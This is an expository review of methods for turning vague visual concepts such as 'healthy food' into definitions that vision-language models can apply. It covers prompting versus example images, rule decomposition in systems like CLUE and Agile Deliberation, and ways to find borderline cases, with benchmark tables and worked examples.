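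### Whether models learn from the same instructions

When a vision-language model is used to judge images, giving it the same material as a human annotator is natural. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this on 100 image collections, from X-rays to volleyball matches. The task is object detection, in which the model has to draw a box around every object in a category. Many of the category names are little help alone. "Block", for example, is a move in volleyball, and the line between "soft plastic" and "hard plastic" is unclear. The researchers had GPT-4o draft instructions for each category from a few labelled examples, then corrected and expanded the drafts by hand.

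The researchers scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, summarises precision and recall over all cutoffs and categories, and requires the boxes to fit. Replacing the bare category names with instructions raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 5.4 to 7.4 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.3 to 6.1. When example images were added to the instructions, Qwen scored 7.5 and Gemini 9.2, still below Gemini's score with the names alone. The researchers suspect that training had fitted the models to short detection prompts in a fixed format.

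A newer version of Gemini handles instructions better. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 20 of the 100 collections. The table shows its results alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier scores on the same 20.

| Model | Names | Instructions | Instructions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.5 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
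| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

The two studies may have worded their prompts differently, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. In the newer study, written instructions raised the scores of both Qwen3-VL models and Gemini 3 Pro by about a point, and raised the score of the older 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL from 7.1 to 10.4. Example images lowered the scores of both Qwen3-VL models and slightly raised Gemini 3 Pro's. The result for human annotators was nearly the opposite, since pictures helped them and longer text didn't.

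Gare and colleagues got better results from the same examples by using them to rewrite the text. Their procedure has the model describe each category from its examples, apply the description to the example images, and collect the worst mistakes. If the model wrongly accepted an object, the procedure identifies how it differs from a true example and adds that difference to the description. If the model missed an object, the procedure identifies what it has in common with the true examples and loosens the description. In one category of sports photographs, the procedure dropped the condition "black jersey" after a missed example and added "actively jumping" after a false match.

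This raised the score of the larger Qwen3-VL model from 11.9 to 19.4. Some of the improvement came from asking the model how confident it was in each box, which the original prompt hadn't done. Gemini 3 Pro gained less, rising from 23.8 to 26.3, partly because of an extra step that rescored its boxes. So the example images contained useful information, but the models used it better as text.

Neither form of prompting matched training on the examples. GroundingDINO, a detection model, reached 33.4 on the same 20 collections after training on ten examples per category. For visual categories that are rare on the internet, a handful of labels can still help more as training data than in a prompt.

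A test from October 2026 helps to explain why models get so little from example images. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B puzzles in which it had to infer a rule from a few example images and their answers, such as which arithmetic operation combines a blue number and a red number. The model solved 99.8% of the puzzles when the researchers supplied the examples as text, and did just as well when it first transcribed the images itself, so it could both see the images and work out the rule. Given the images directly, it solved 78.3% with a question that hinted at the task but only 44.8% with a general instruction to look at the examples, so it had been relying on the hint in the text.

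Larger models show the same unevenness. Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.1% on five tasks with the general instruction. Its scores were near-perfect on shapes but only 36.1% on a task with clocks. Much of the weakness seems to come from a lack of suitable training. Shabtay and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on about 23,600 puzzles whose text never stated the rule, and its average on the five tasks rose from 59.0% to 76.2%, about the same as Opus 5's. If developers add such data to their standard training, example images could soon become much more useful in prompts.

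Other research is consistent with a bias towards text. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) studied seven models that wrote captions after seeing examples, and found that they attended mainly to the text of the examples. Training a model to follow instructions makes it better at applying a written definition, but could also make it rely less on examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) is more optimistic about examples. It tested up to 32 per prompt and balanced their labels where possible, so that a model couldn't do better just by learning which answer was more common. Users who add examples to a prompt would benefit from the same precaution, because ten rejected salads in a row could bias the model towards rejection.

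None of these experiments used a personal yes-or-no concept such as healthy food. Detection requires a model to place boxes, and the puzzles have exact rules, whereas an example of healthy food only has to shift the model's judgement. Still, the bias towards text suggests that a user who includes a picture of a salad with bacon should also write "out of scope because of the bacon", so that the model has the reason even if it makes little use of the picture. The user can then test the definition with and without the pictures and keep the version that agrees better with their labels.

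### How well people write rules and prompts

If models use text best, much depends on how well ordinary users can write it. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) directly compared writing with labelling, though it used text rather than images. The 37 participants, who had no programming experience, imagined that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to filter the comments under videos about gun control.

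Each participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" to create their own test set. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. The labelling tool trained a simple classifier on comments the participant marked, and selected comments with uncertain predictions for them to mark next. The rule tool removed comments containing combinations of words the participant chose, allowed exceptions, and suggested similar words to add. The prompting tool sent the participant's description of unwanted comments, with optional examples, to a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

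Prompting gave the best results, with an F1 0.105 higher than rules and 0.141 higher than labels. Almost all of the gain came from recall, which was more than 0.2 higher than with either alternative, while precision was about the same as with rules. GPT-4 could generalise from a short description to insults that the participant hadn't listed. With prompting, participants reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average.

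After that, they made little progress. Precision levelled off or fell with both rules and prompts, partly because participants kept adding new kinds of comments to remove, which took less thought than narrowing an existing description. Some couldn't get GPT-4 to remove serious personal attacks but keep mild insults, which is the problem of vague words again. Other errors were baffling. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and another's kept letting through an unwanted comment even after the participant pasted it into the prompt as an example.

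The other tools were no easier to refine. The rule tool showed which words had triggered a removal, but participants often couldn't fix the problem because the same word was harmless in another comment. With the labelling tool, participants couldn't tell which labels had caused a mistake, so they could only label more. It still kept improving throughout the 15 minutes, as did the rule tool, though from a much lower start. A longer session might have narrowed the gap.

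The results would probably favour prompting even more today, since the study used a version of GPT-4 that is long out of date. Two features of the study limit what it can show about images. Keyword rules have no real counterpart for images, because a program can check whether a comment contains a word, but checking whether a salad contains mayonnaise takes a vision model. Any written rule for images is therefore a prompt, though it can be more or less structured. Participants also labelled their test comments before using the tools, so if their views changed while they were writing, the test counted the change as an error.

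### When each form is worth its cost

Participants had no clear favourite among the three tools, even though prompting scored better. They found prompts easiest when they could already state a general preference, such as removing hate speech. Rules suited them when they wanted to avoid one specific topic, such as a recent bombing, and knew which words would identify it. Labelling was easiest when they could recognise unwanted comments but couldn't say what the comments had in common. They also rated labelling the least mentally demanding.

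For image concepts, a written definition is the sensible starting point for anyone who can describe what they want. It takes a few minutes to write, and the user can read and correct it. Someone who can recognise a beautiful image but can't explain what makes it beautiful will do better to label a batch of pictures first and then look for the reasons behind their choices. Several participants in the comment study combined the forms on their own initiative. They added misjudged comments to their prompts as examples, or replaced a broad description with a list of specific words so that GPT-4 would generalise less.

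For a platform with billions of images, running a large vision-language model on every picture may be too expensive, whereas a small network that uses stored embeddings costs very little per image. It is then worth collecting hundreds of labels to train the small network, and a prompted model can supply many of them, as in Toubal and colleagues' system. The user should check a sample of those labels, because a network trained on them will reproduce any misinterpretation of the definition.

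Illustrated instructions take the most work to prepare, since someone has to find good pictures of the rare and difficult cases. That work is worthwhile when many people will read them, such as a team of moderators in training. For a model, the same pictures may be more useful as a source of new sentences for the definition than as illustrations.

Even a user who chooses a purely written definition needs some labels to test each edit, and labelling a hundred images takes only about three minutes. The user should set some of these images aside and not look at them while revising the text, because revisions can fit the definition to the images the user has looked at without improving it on the rest of the collection.

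## Breaking a broad idea into conditions a model can check

A model deciding whether a picture shows healthy food has to interpret "healthy" and inspect the plate at the same time. Decomposition separates these two tasks. A person or a language model splits the broad idea into simpler conditions, such as "the dish contains vegetables" and "nothing on the plate is deep-fried", and a vision model then checks the picture against each one. Each condition is easier to check than the original idea, but together they may not match what the user meant.

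### Turning a concept into questions

Toubal and colleagues built Modeling Collaborator in 2024, when vision models often misjudged subtle concepts. They gave an image of a tuna salad to PaLI-X, a Google model that answers questions about pictures. It answered no to "Is this tuna gourmet?" but yes to "Could this be an image of gourmet tuna?", and adding "Are you sure?" to the first question made its answer uncertain. They argued that a food critic would rely on more concrete facts: ahi tuna probably counts as gourmet, and canned tuna and tuna sandwiches probably don't.

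Their system gives this work to a language model, PaLM 2:

1. The user enters a concept name and, optionally, a description. If there is no description, PaLM 2 writes one, which the user can edit.
2. PaLM 2 lists the attributes that an image must have and those that rule it out, and splits complicated attributes into simpler ones.
3. It turns the attributes into questions, such as "does the image contain food", "is the food tuna" and "is it tuna steak".
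4. PaLI-X answers each question about the picture, usually with a yes or no, and a second version of PaLI-X writes a detailed caption.
5. PaLM 2 reads the answers and the caption, accepts or rejects the image, and gives its reasons.

The last step first rejects any image that has an out-of-scope attribute, then rejects any remaining image that lacks a required one. For example, the description of gourmet tuna excludes sandwiches, so even an elegant tuna sandwich is rejected.

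PaLM 2 doesn't receive the image, and its instructions tell it to rely strictly on the answers it receives. A detail therefore can't affect its decision unless a question covers it or the caption mentions it, and a wrong answer from PaLI-X can easily lead to a wrong decision.

Toubal and colleagues compared the system with PaLI-X on the 14 concepts from Agile Modeling. PaLI-X answered a single question, "Is this an image of X?" They judged both against the users' own labels.

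| Method | Concepts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | All 14 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Modeling Collaborator | All 14 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| One question | Seven hard | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Modeling Collaborator | Seven hard | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Average precision rose by 17 points and recall fell by 13, so the system mostly became stricter. The decision rules make this likely, because each added condition rejects some in-scope images along with the out-of-scope ones. Suppose an in-scope image has to pass five checks, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The image then passes all five 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. An out-of-scope image that should fail two of the checks gets through only if the model errs on both, which happens at most 0.05² = 0.25% of the time.

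The gain in F1 may be larger than reported, because several printed F1 scores don't match the precision and recall beside them. For "healthy dish", a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.61 give an F1 of 0.71, but the printed figure is 0.61. Recalculating every row gives an average F1 of about 0.78 for all 14 concepts and 0.73 for the hard ones.

The system didn't help with every concept. For four of them, including gourmet tuna and pie charts, its scores were identical to those of the single question. For simple concepts such as "cat", it could do worse than PaLI-X alone, and a long, complicated description of something simple could also lower accuracy. The researchers therefore wrote six variants of the procedure, but the user still had to label 100 images to choose the best variant for each concept. Questions about exclusions sometimes made the system reject too much, so one setting turned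 them off.

Because the full procedure takes a lot of computation, the system also labels about 3,000 images per concept to train a small network. On the hard concepts, these networks averaged 0.60 in area under the precision-recall curve, the same as networks trained on about 600 of the user's own labels. The averages match only because of one concept, "hand pointing", where networks trained on the automatic labels scored 0.81 and those trained on the user's labels scored 0.50. On the other six concepts, training on the user's labels gave a higher average, about 0.61 compared with 0.56.

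### Rewriting rules until they score as objective

Modeling Collaborator prompts its language model for objective attributes but never measures whether they are objective. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) added such a measurement in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*. CLUE, their system from Meta, checks images against 14 safety rules about nudity, sexual poses and injuries. They argue that a rule like "should not depict sexual content" creates many borderline cases that even human experts struggle to settle.

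A language model rates each rule's objectivity from 1 to 10. If a rule scores below 9, the model revises it until it reaches 9, a threshold the researchers chose because perfect objectivity is hard to achieve. Seven of the 14 rules initially scored below 9. The lowest-scoring rule, at 6, prohibited pictures of people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way". The rewritten rule prohibits an angle of more than 90 degrees between the legs and scores 9. People can adjust the angle limit.

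The score is only a model's estimate. The rule against pictures of people taking a shower or bath scored 10 in the original list and 9 in the rewritten one, even though its wording was the same. A one-point difference therefore means little, but it can determine whether the system rewrites a rule.

CLUE applies the finished rules one at a time. To save time, it first uses CLIP to skip rules whose text has little similarity to the image. On the test images, this removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those the images broke.

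### An injury rule as AND and OR

Even a single rule can be too complicated. One of CLUE's rules prohibits pictures of people or animals with visible, bloody injuries that seem likely to kill them soon. When the researchers gave GPT-4o this whole rule and a picture that didn't break it, the model answered wrongly in all ten attempts, but it judged the relevant part of the rule correctly by itself. CLUE therefore has a language model, Llama 3.1, split each rule into preconditions:

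violation = (P or A) and B and D

P means people are visible, A means animals are visible, B means the body has visible, bloody injuries, and D means the injuries seem to cause imminent death. The picture breaks the rule only if the whole expression is true.

| Picture | P or A | B | D | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer with a deep, bleeding chest wound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man with a bleeding, scraped knee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
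| Soldier lying in a dusty uniform after a fall | Yes | No | No | No |
| Blood on an empty pavement | No | No | No | No |

The "or" lets one rule cover people and animals. If any condition joined by "and" is clearly false, the picture isn't flagged. The second row shows why splitting the rule helps. A model that associates blood with danger might flag a scraped knee when given the whole rule, but it has less reason to classify the injury as fatal.

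Splitting a description into conditions can also lose how they relate to each other. Suppose a man with a bloody nose kneels beside a dog with fatal injuries that don't bleed. The man satisfies B and the dog satisfies D, so a model that checks each condition separately could report a violation, although neither body meets the full description. The decomposition has to specify that the conditions apply to the same body.

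### Correcting for what the model expects

CLUE checks a precondition by asking the vision model for a yes or no and reading the probabilities it gives to the two words. The score of image x on condition c is

M(x, c) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The obvious cutoff of 0.5 works badly for unusual events. InternVL2-76B, one of the tested models, scored many pictures of fatal injuries below 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the model's training data, which gave such injuries a very low prior probability.

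To correct for this, CLUE asks the same question without the picture and records the score, M(none, c). It accepts the condition if the picture raises the score by more than 0.8 × (1 − M(none, c)), and rejects it if the picture lowers the score by more than 0.3 × M(none, c). If the score without the picture is 0.2, CLUE accepts the condition when the score with the picture is above 0.84 and rejects it when that score is below 0.14. A score of 0.45, which a simple cutoff would reject, remains undecided.

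A second correction deals with misleading surroundings. In one picture, a smaller InternVL2 model treated blood on the ground and on an animal's legs as evidence of a slit throat. CLUE tries to locate the main object, removes it from the picture and repeats the question. If the score drops by more than 0.6, the evidence was in the object, and CLUE accepts the condition. In cases still undecided, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

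The researchers tested CLUE on about 700 generated images that break a rule and 700 that come close without breaking one. They compared it with a single prompt containing all 14 rules. The table shows F1 scores. For the single prompt, it gives the better score of direct answering and step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | All rules in one prompt | CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 0.534 | 0.866 |
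| InternVL2, 8B | 0.573 | 0.879 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 0.705 | 0.871 |
| InternVL2, 76B | 0.846 | 0.949 |

Splitting the rules into preconditions explains only a small part of CLUE's improvement. Without this step, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.7% with the 8B InternVL2 model and from 86.2% to 82.2% with LLaVA. Without the corrected probabilities, the InternVL2 model's accuracy fell to 66.6%. Much of CLUE's success came from this correction, which a user can't make just by editing the text of a definition.

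Splitting the injury rule into conditions didn't help the largest model. With three of the four simpler prompts, the model classified all of that rule's test pictures correctly, while CLUE scored 96.3%. Two of those three prompts asked only whether the picture was inappropriate for public viewing. The fatal wounds and scraped knees in the test probably differed enough for the model to separate them using a general sense of what is shocking.

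All four models date from 2024, and current models need less help with a rule of this length. CLUE is also slow, averaging 102 seconds per image with the largest model on four data-centre GPUs.

### Letting the user choose the parts

In CLUE, a person can adjust a number after the language model rewrites the rule. Agile Deliberation, by Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, involves the user while the definition is still being developed, in a stage called scoping.

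The system first checks whether the concept combines several ideas. "Before and after achievements" combines a before-and-after layout with an achievement, so a language model splits it into two unit concepts. "Healthy food" can stay whole. The design allows up to three unit concepts because people find larger numbers hard to reason about, but the published prompt asks for no more than two.

The prompt also tells the model not to define subjective words at this step. The model may split "a beautiful painting" into "a painting" and "the painting is beautiful", but it must not explain what makes a painting beautiful. It must not add information either, even a word like "clearly", which would exclude partly hidden paintings.

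The model then proposes sub-categories of each unit concept. Under its instructions, these should be familiar groups that most people could recognise in a picture. For fruit, "citrus fruits" is suitable but "fruits with red internal flesh" isn't. For health products, "dietary supplements" is suitable but "vitamin C supplements" is too narrow. Each description names the group and at most three examples.

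The system uses a separate prompt to find things that the user's words exclude but the user may want, because splitting the user's phrase into finer parts would never find them. Someone who asks for pictures of "health supplements" that promote wellness may be interested in wellness products generally, so the system might suggest fresh fruit, yoga mats or spa treatments.

For each suggested sub-category, the system retrieves matching pictures from the user's image collection. For "healthy food", one user saw suggestions for healthy drinks, for raw ingredients and farm scenes, and for pictures where food isn't the main subject. The user can include a sub-category, exclude it, or discard it if it doesn't describe a meaningful visual pattern. The pictures help because a user who reads "raw ingredients" might think of a sack of flour, while the collection may be full of attractively arranged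 vegetables.

The choices become the definition's lists of inclusions and exclusions. If "and" joins several unit concepts, an image has to satisfy the lists for every one of them. The sample definition of healthy food from earlier has only one unit concept, so its logic is

(healthy dish or healthy drink) and not (processed food or raw ingredients or food not the main subject)

The "or" suits concepts that come in several forms. If every item on the list were required, a smoothie would also have to be a dish. Each exclusion, however, is enough on its own to reject an image. The sample definition counts whipped cream as processed food, so it excludes a fruit smoothie with a spoonful of cream on top, even if the user wouldn't mind the cream.

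This approach helps because a category can be easy to check without containing a measurement. Most people can recognise a smoothie, and the user can tell whether smoothies belong. But nobody has tested scoping on its own. The later user study evaluated the whole system, with an updated Modeling Collaborator as an automated baseline. Users may also accept a plausible suggestion that they would never have written themselves, and the study wasn't designed to detect this.

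### Whether smaller questions give better answers

Most direct comparisons of split and whole criteria use language models that grade text, and their results conflict. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found no consistent benefit from splitting a general scoring guide into parts. On one task, splitting lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human raters from 0.536 to 0.167, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Llama's fell similarly. The method of combining the partial scores appeared to matter as much as the parts.

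Splitting the material being judged, rather than the criteria, also gave mixed results. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), models checked whether sources supported an answer, judging it either as a whole or piece by piece. Judging the whole answer was more accurate by 7 to 16 points on one dataset and 2 to 7 points on another, but judging the pieces was at least as accurate on a third.

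The best evidence for splitting a broad idea into conditions comes from web design, which is also a visual field. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) compared a judge that scores several qualities of a web page with one that gives a single score. On 200 pairs of pages, the judge with several scores agreed with people's preferences 43.3% more often. Part of this gain probably came from fewer ties, because ties didn't count as agreement and a single coarse score often rates both pages the same.

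Splitting rules into separate checks can also change the verdict, even if the wording of every rule stays the same. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) tested six language models on 500 conversations and 57 rules for chatbots. Each model judged the conversations against the rules one at a time and then all together. In one conversation, a chatbot said that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but flagged no violation when given the full set.

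The two methods disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules and on 40% to 80% when there were all 57. In nearly all the significant shifts on individual rules, models were more lenient when they saw the full set. If image models behave similarly, they will let more pictures through when they check a definition's exclusions together than when they check each one separately. Liao and colleagues measured consistency, so their results don't show which verdict a user would prefer.

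Real rules often interact in ways a simple list can't express. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the public moderation policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 conditions and 92 relations between them. Some relations are exceptions, as when a policy prohibits violent images but allows those that raise awareness. Others are gates, as when a prohibition applies only to people who share an image to celebrate the violence.

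Ten vision-language models had to identify which conditions an image and its text met and, in a separate task, how the conditions in a policy were related. The scores are F1, averaged over the possible answers.

| | Conditions | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on each task | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 63.0 | 37.1 |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 |

The two tasks have different answer formats, which could explain the small gap for the best models but is less likely to explain the gap for the smaller model. Models were also better at judging conditions about visible content than conditions about purpose, such as whether someone posted an image for education. A picture of a wound often doesn't show why someone shared it.

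Supplying the conditions and relations in the prompt helped only a little. On a third task, deciding whether there was enough information for a verdict, it changed models' scores by −3.8 to +5.5 points. A user can avoid some of this difficulty by writing the logic down once, so that the model only checks conditions and ordinary software combines the answers. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) builds its test labels this way. Annotators record facts about each image, and a program applies the policy.

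### Precise criteria that miss the point

CLUE presents one experiment as direct evidence for objective rules. Accuracy rose from 74% with the original rule about "suggestive" poses to 98% with the 90-degree rule, in a test of 50 generated images that broke the rule and 50 that didn't.

However, the researchers had an image generator produce the first 50 from a description of legs more than 90 degrees apart. The labels therefore came from the angle rule, and a model could lose points even if it applied the word "suggestive" exactly as a moderator would. The descriptions for the other 50 included someone standing with one foot slightly forward and someone sitting cross-legged in casual shorts. These poses aren't close to the 90-degree limit, so the model hardly had to estimate an angle. The experiment shows that a sharp rule is easier to apply to clear cases, but not that the rule matches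 what anyone wanted to prohibit. The angle rule prohibits a picture of a diver in mid-air with legs wide apart, which isn't suggestive, and allows a suggestive pose with the legs together.

Another of CLUE's rewrites changed what a rule covers. The original rule prohibited pictures of someone lying on a bed next to another person, while the new version prohibits two people lying on a bed and touching. The "safe" test images include two people on a bed who aren't touching. The original rule prohibited this, so the test would mark a model wrong for following it.

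Two kinds of error are involved. Let a be the share of images on which the model departs from the written rule, and let f be the share on which the rule departs from the user's judgement. For yes-or-no decisions, the share e on which the model disagrees with the user lies between two limits:

|a − f| ≤ e ≤ a + f

The angle experiment measured a, which was 2%, but it provides no information about f. If f is large, even following the rule perfectly won't help.

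Suppose a user of a food filter replaces "healthy food" with "vegetables or fruit cover at least half of the visible food". The new criterion is precise, and a model can check it fairly well from a picture.

| Picture | The rule | The user |
|---|---|---|
| Green salad with a little oil | In | In |
| Grilled salmon with some broccoli | Out | In |
| Oatmeal with a few berries | Out | In |
| Plate of French fries | In | Out |
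| Vegetable tempura | In | Out |
| Pepperoni pizza | Out | Out |

Consider an invented example with ordinary numbers, in which the user would accept 40 of 100 pictures. With the vague phrase, the model accepts 60, including 38 that the user wants, which gives an F1 of 0.76. The precise rule accepts 45, including 25 that the user wants, so a model that applies it perfectly has an F1 of only 0.59, and its answers differ from the user's on 35 pictures. If the model misapplies the rule to 2 pictures, its answers differ from the user's on between 33 and 37. Yet it would score 98% accuracy on a test labeled with the rule, and it would score lower with the vague phrase.

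Toubal and colleagues' "healthy dish" concept may be a real example. The user described it as healthy food that is low in carbs. When a model was asked a single question about healthy dishes, it found every dish the user had accepted, but only 38% of the pictures it accepted were right. Modeling Collaborator, which worked from the full description, raised precision to 84% but missed 39% of the dishes the user wanted. The user may have accepted some high-carb dishes despite the description, or the models may have misjudged the carbs. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but the user could find out by looking at the missed dishes.

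Agreement between models is also a poor test of a criterion, because clearer wording can lead every model to the same wrong reading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified text-grading criteria without using human labels. Models that applied the clarified criteria agreed more with one another but did not agree more with people.

Lawyers have long faced a similar trade-off. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that clear, rigid rules adapt poorly to new situations, while broad standards adapt better but need courts to keep their interpretation consistent. AI systems have no such courts, so the paper favours revising ambiguous rules. Its revisions made a panel of model interpreters agree more often on 5,000 real chatbot conversations, though here too the measure was agreement between interpreters.

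Liao and colleagues added a safeguard to this kind of revision. Their method looks for the set of rules C that minimises

(worst ambiguity of C) + λ × (departure of C from the original intent)

Ambiguity is the entropy of a panel's verdicts, which is zero when every judge agrees. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for changing the meaning. Without this penalty, the method could remove all ambiguity by prohibiting everything. CLUE's loop has no such penalty and rewards only objectivity. The penalty offers limited protection, because a model also scores the departure from the original intent and has only the original text to go by. If the user never wrote down that fries don't count, the penalty can't protect that preference. The researchers say that people should check every set of rules the method produces.

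A precise rule can still be worth using even if it is somewhat less faithful to what the user means. A platform with thousands of moderators may prefer an angle limit because everyone can apply it the same way and people who post pictures can learn it in advance. Someone sorting their own recipe photos gains little from that consistency and has more reason to keep a vague word that the model already interprets correctly.

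Before replacing a vague criterion with a precise one, the user can search for pictures on which the two criteria would disagree. For the half-a-plate rule, these include fries, tempura and grilled fish, and a few of each would expose the problem. Searching for typical healthy dishes would mostly return salads, on which the two criteria agree.

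## Finding the cases the user has not yet decided

Comparing two criteria on the same pictures requires both to be written already. A user with only one definition of healthy food needs another way to find what it leaves undecided. Software can search for borderline images, select items for which several models give different answers, or ask the user questions. These methods take different amounts of work and reveal different kinds of uncertainty.

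### Why the model's confidence is a poor guide

One way to find undecided cases is to show the user the images about which the model is least certain, as margin sampling does for a small classifier trained on the user's labels. Wang and colleagues argue that this suits a prompted vision-language model badly, because such a model can be confident about images that people find ambiguous or uncertain about ones they find easy. They cite two 2025 studies of model uncertainty for this claim but didn't measure the mismatch in their own classifier.

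A model's confidence would be a poor guide to which cases the user has not yet decided, even if it were accurate on average. Confidence can be low because the picture is unclear, as with a badly lit salad, rather than because the definition is. It can also be high for a case the user has never considered, such as a still-life painting of fruit when the definition mentions fruit. Selecting the images with the lowest confidence would therefore show the user the salad and leave out the painting.

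### Why searching by hand stalls

In one user study, participants who looked for borderline images by hand tried an average of 7.3 search queries and often stayed with one narrow kind of ambiguity. One person kept searching for healthy food combined with fried food, such as a vegetable smoothie with fried chicken. Another said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions."

Doubtful cases are hard to find with a search engine because the user has to describe them, and a user who can describe a case has already noticed it. Participants who used Agile Deliberation came across a wider range of problems, including meals with high-carbohydrate ingredients and pictures in which food wasn't the main subject.

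### From a definition to five pictures

Agile Deliberation first has a language model write the searches. The model receives the current definition and the earlier searches, and describes new kinds of borderline image in fewer than 20 words each, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings" or "sweet fruit juice". The system retrieves 50 to 100 images for each description because the model may describe scenes that don't exist in the collection or that the search engine can't find accurately.

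The system then removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining images by appearance. An image encoder turns each image x into an embedding, z(x). A method called dictionary learning looks for a set of shared patterns, stored in a matrix W, from which it can approximately rebuild every image:

z(x) ≈ W α(x)

The sparse code α(x) lists the weight of each pattern in the image. Most of its entries are zero, so each image is a mixture of only a few patterns. One pattern might correspond to creamy toppings and another to bowls photographed from above, although nobody has to name them. Images with similar sparse codes form a cluster, and clusters can overlap.

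A user has time for only a few clusters, and the system doesn't know in advance which will be worth seeing. Wang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine but has to try the others to find out which one that is. Here, each cluster is a machine. Its reward measures how useful its images were, for example the share of classifier errors that the user corrected or the amount of feedback the user wrote. In round t, the system shows the cluster m with the highest score:

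score(m) = μ̂(m) + β √(ln t / n(m))

μ̂(m) is the cluster's average reward so far, n(m) is the number of times the system has shown it, and β is a weight. The second term is a bonus for clusters that the user has rarely seen, whose average reward is still uncertain. Researchers call the sum an upper confidence bound, because it is an optimistic estimate of how rewarding the cluster might be.

In an invented example, the system has reached round 10 with a weight of 1 and three clusters to choose from:

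| Cluster | Average reward | Times shown | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creamy salads | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Fruit juices | 0.4 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Granola bars | 0.2 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.27 |

The system shows fruit juices, even though creamy salads have been more rewarding. If the juices earn 0.4 again, their score falls to 1.29 in the next round, level with granola bars, because the user will have seen more of them. With any weight below about 0.44, the system would have stayed with creamy salads in round 10.

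The parameters that the researchers list for their prototype use a simpler score without the square root. Half the weight goes to the share of a cluster's viewed images that the model got wrong, 30% to the share on which the user wrote feedback, 15% to how much of the cluster is still unseen, and 5% to the spread of the user's ratings. They chose the weights in preliminary experiments. In the bandit formula, the bonus grows without limit as the number of times a cluster has been shown approaches zero, so every cluster gets shown. In the simpler score, an unseen cluster has no recorded mistakes or feedback and earns points only for being new, so it could easily rank below a cluster where the model keeps making errors.

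Images that look alike can be ambiguous for different reasons. Two images of salads may fall into the same cluster, even though one is ambiguous because of the dressing and the other because the salad is at the edge of a family photograph. The system therefore samples 25 images from the chosen cluster and has a vision-language model write one sentence for each, explaining what makes it ambiguous.

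The prompt for this step instructs the model to classify the image, then assume that the user gave the opposite answer and work out what in the definition could explain the difference. The model then judges whether this explanation is plausible, and leaves the summary blank if the image is clear-cut. One sample summary in the prompt is about two people using sign language, where the definition doesn't settle whether signing counts as "chatting". Assuming the opposite answer makes the model look for gaps that a simple question about ambiguity might miss. It could also produce far-fetched doubts, and only the same model's judgement filters them out.

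Finally, the system converts the sentences into embeddings and looks for a cluster of at least five. It starts with a strict limit on the distance between embeddings and loosens it in small steps until it finds a large enough cluster. The user then sees five pictures that raise the same issue, such as how much cream a healthy dish can contain. Finding a rule is easier with these than with five unrelated pictures, because the user can compare a dish with a drizzle of cream to one with a ladleful.

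As with scoping, nobody has tested the retrieval on its own, so nobody knows how many of the retrieved images the user was undecided about. The reward may also be a weak proxy for the user's indecision. A cluster scores highly when the model makes mistakes on it, but the user may already have firm views on those images, and the definition may even state them. The system would then spend several rounds on a weakness of the model, which could still improve the classifier but wouldn't help the user make up their mind.

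### Sending people the items on which models disagree

Borderline retrieval relies on one model's account of what is ambiguous. Another approach is to give several models the same definition and look for the items they label differently. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had written a codebook that defined 29 teaching moves. Six language models from different companies applied an early version of it to 6,595 tutor utterances that the experts had never seen.

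The researchers measured the disagreement on each utterance u by its normalised vote entropy:

D(u) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. The score is 0 when all the models choose the same label and 1 when each chooses a different one. A 2–2–2 split among six models scores 0.61. For an image filter, which has only two labels, even a 3–3 split scores just 0.39, and a 5–1 split scores 0.25. The ranking of images still works, but a cutoff borrowed from a task with many labels would be too high.

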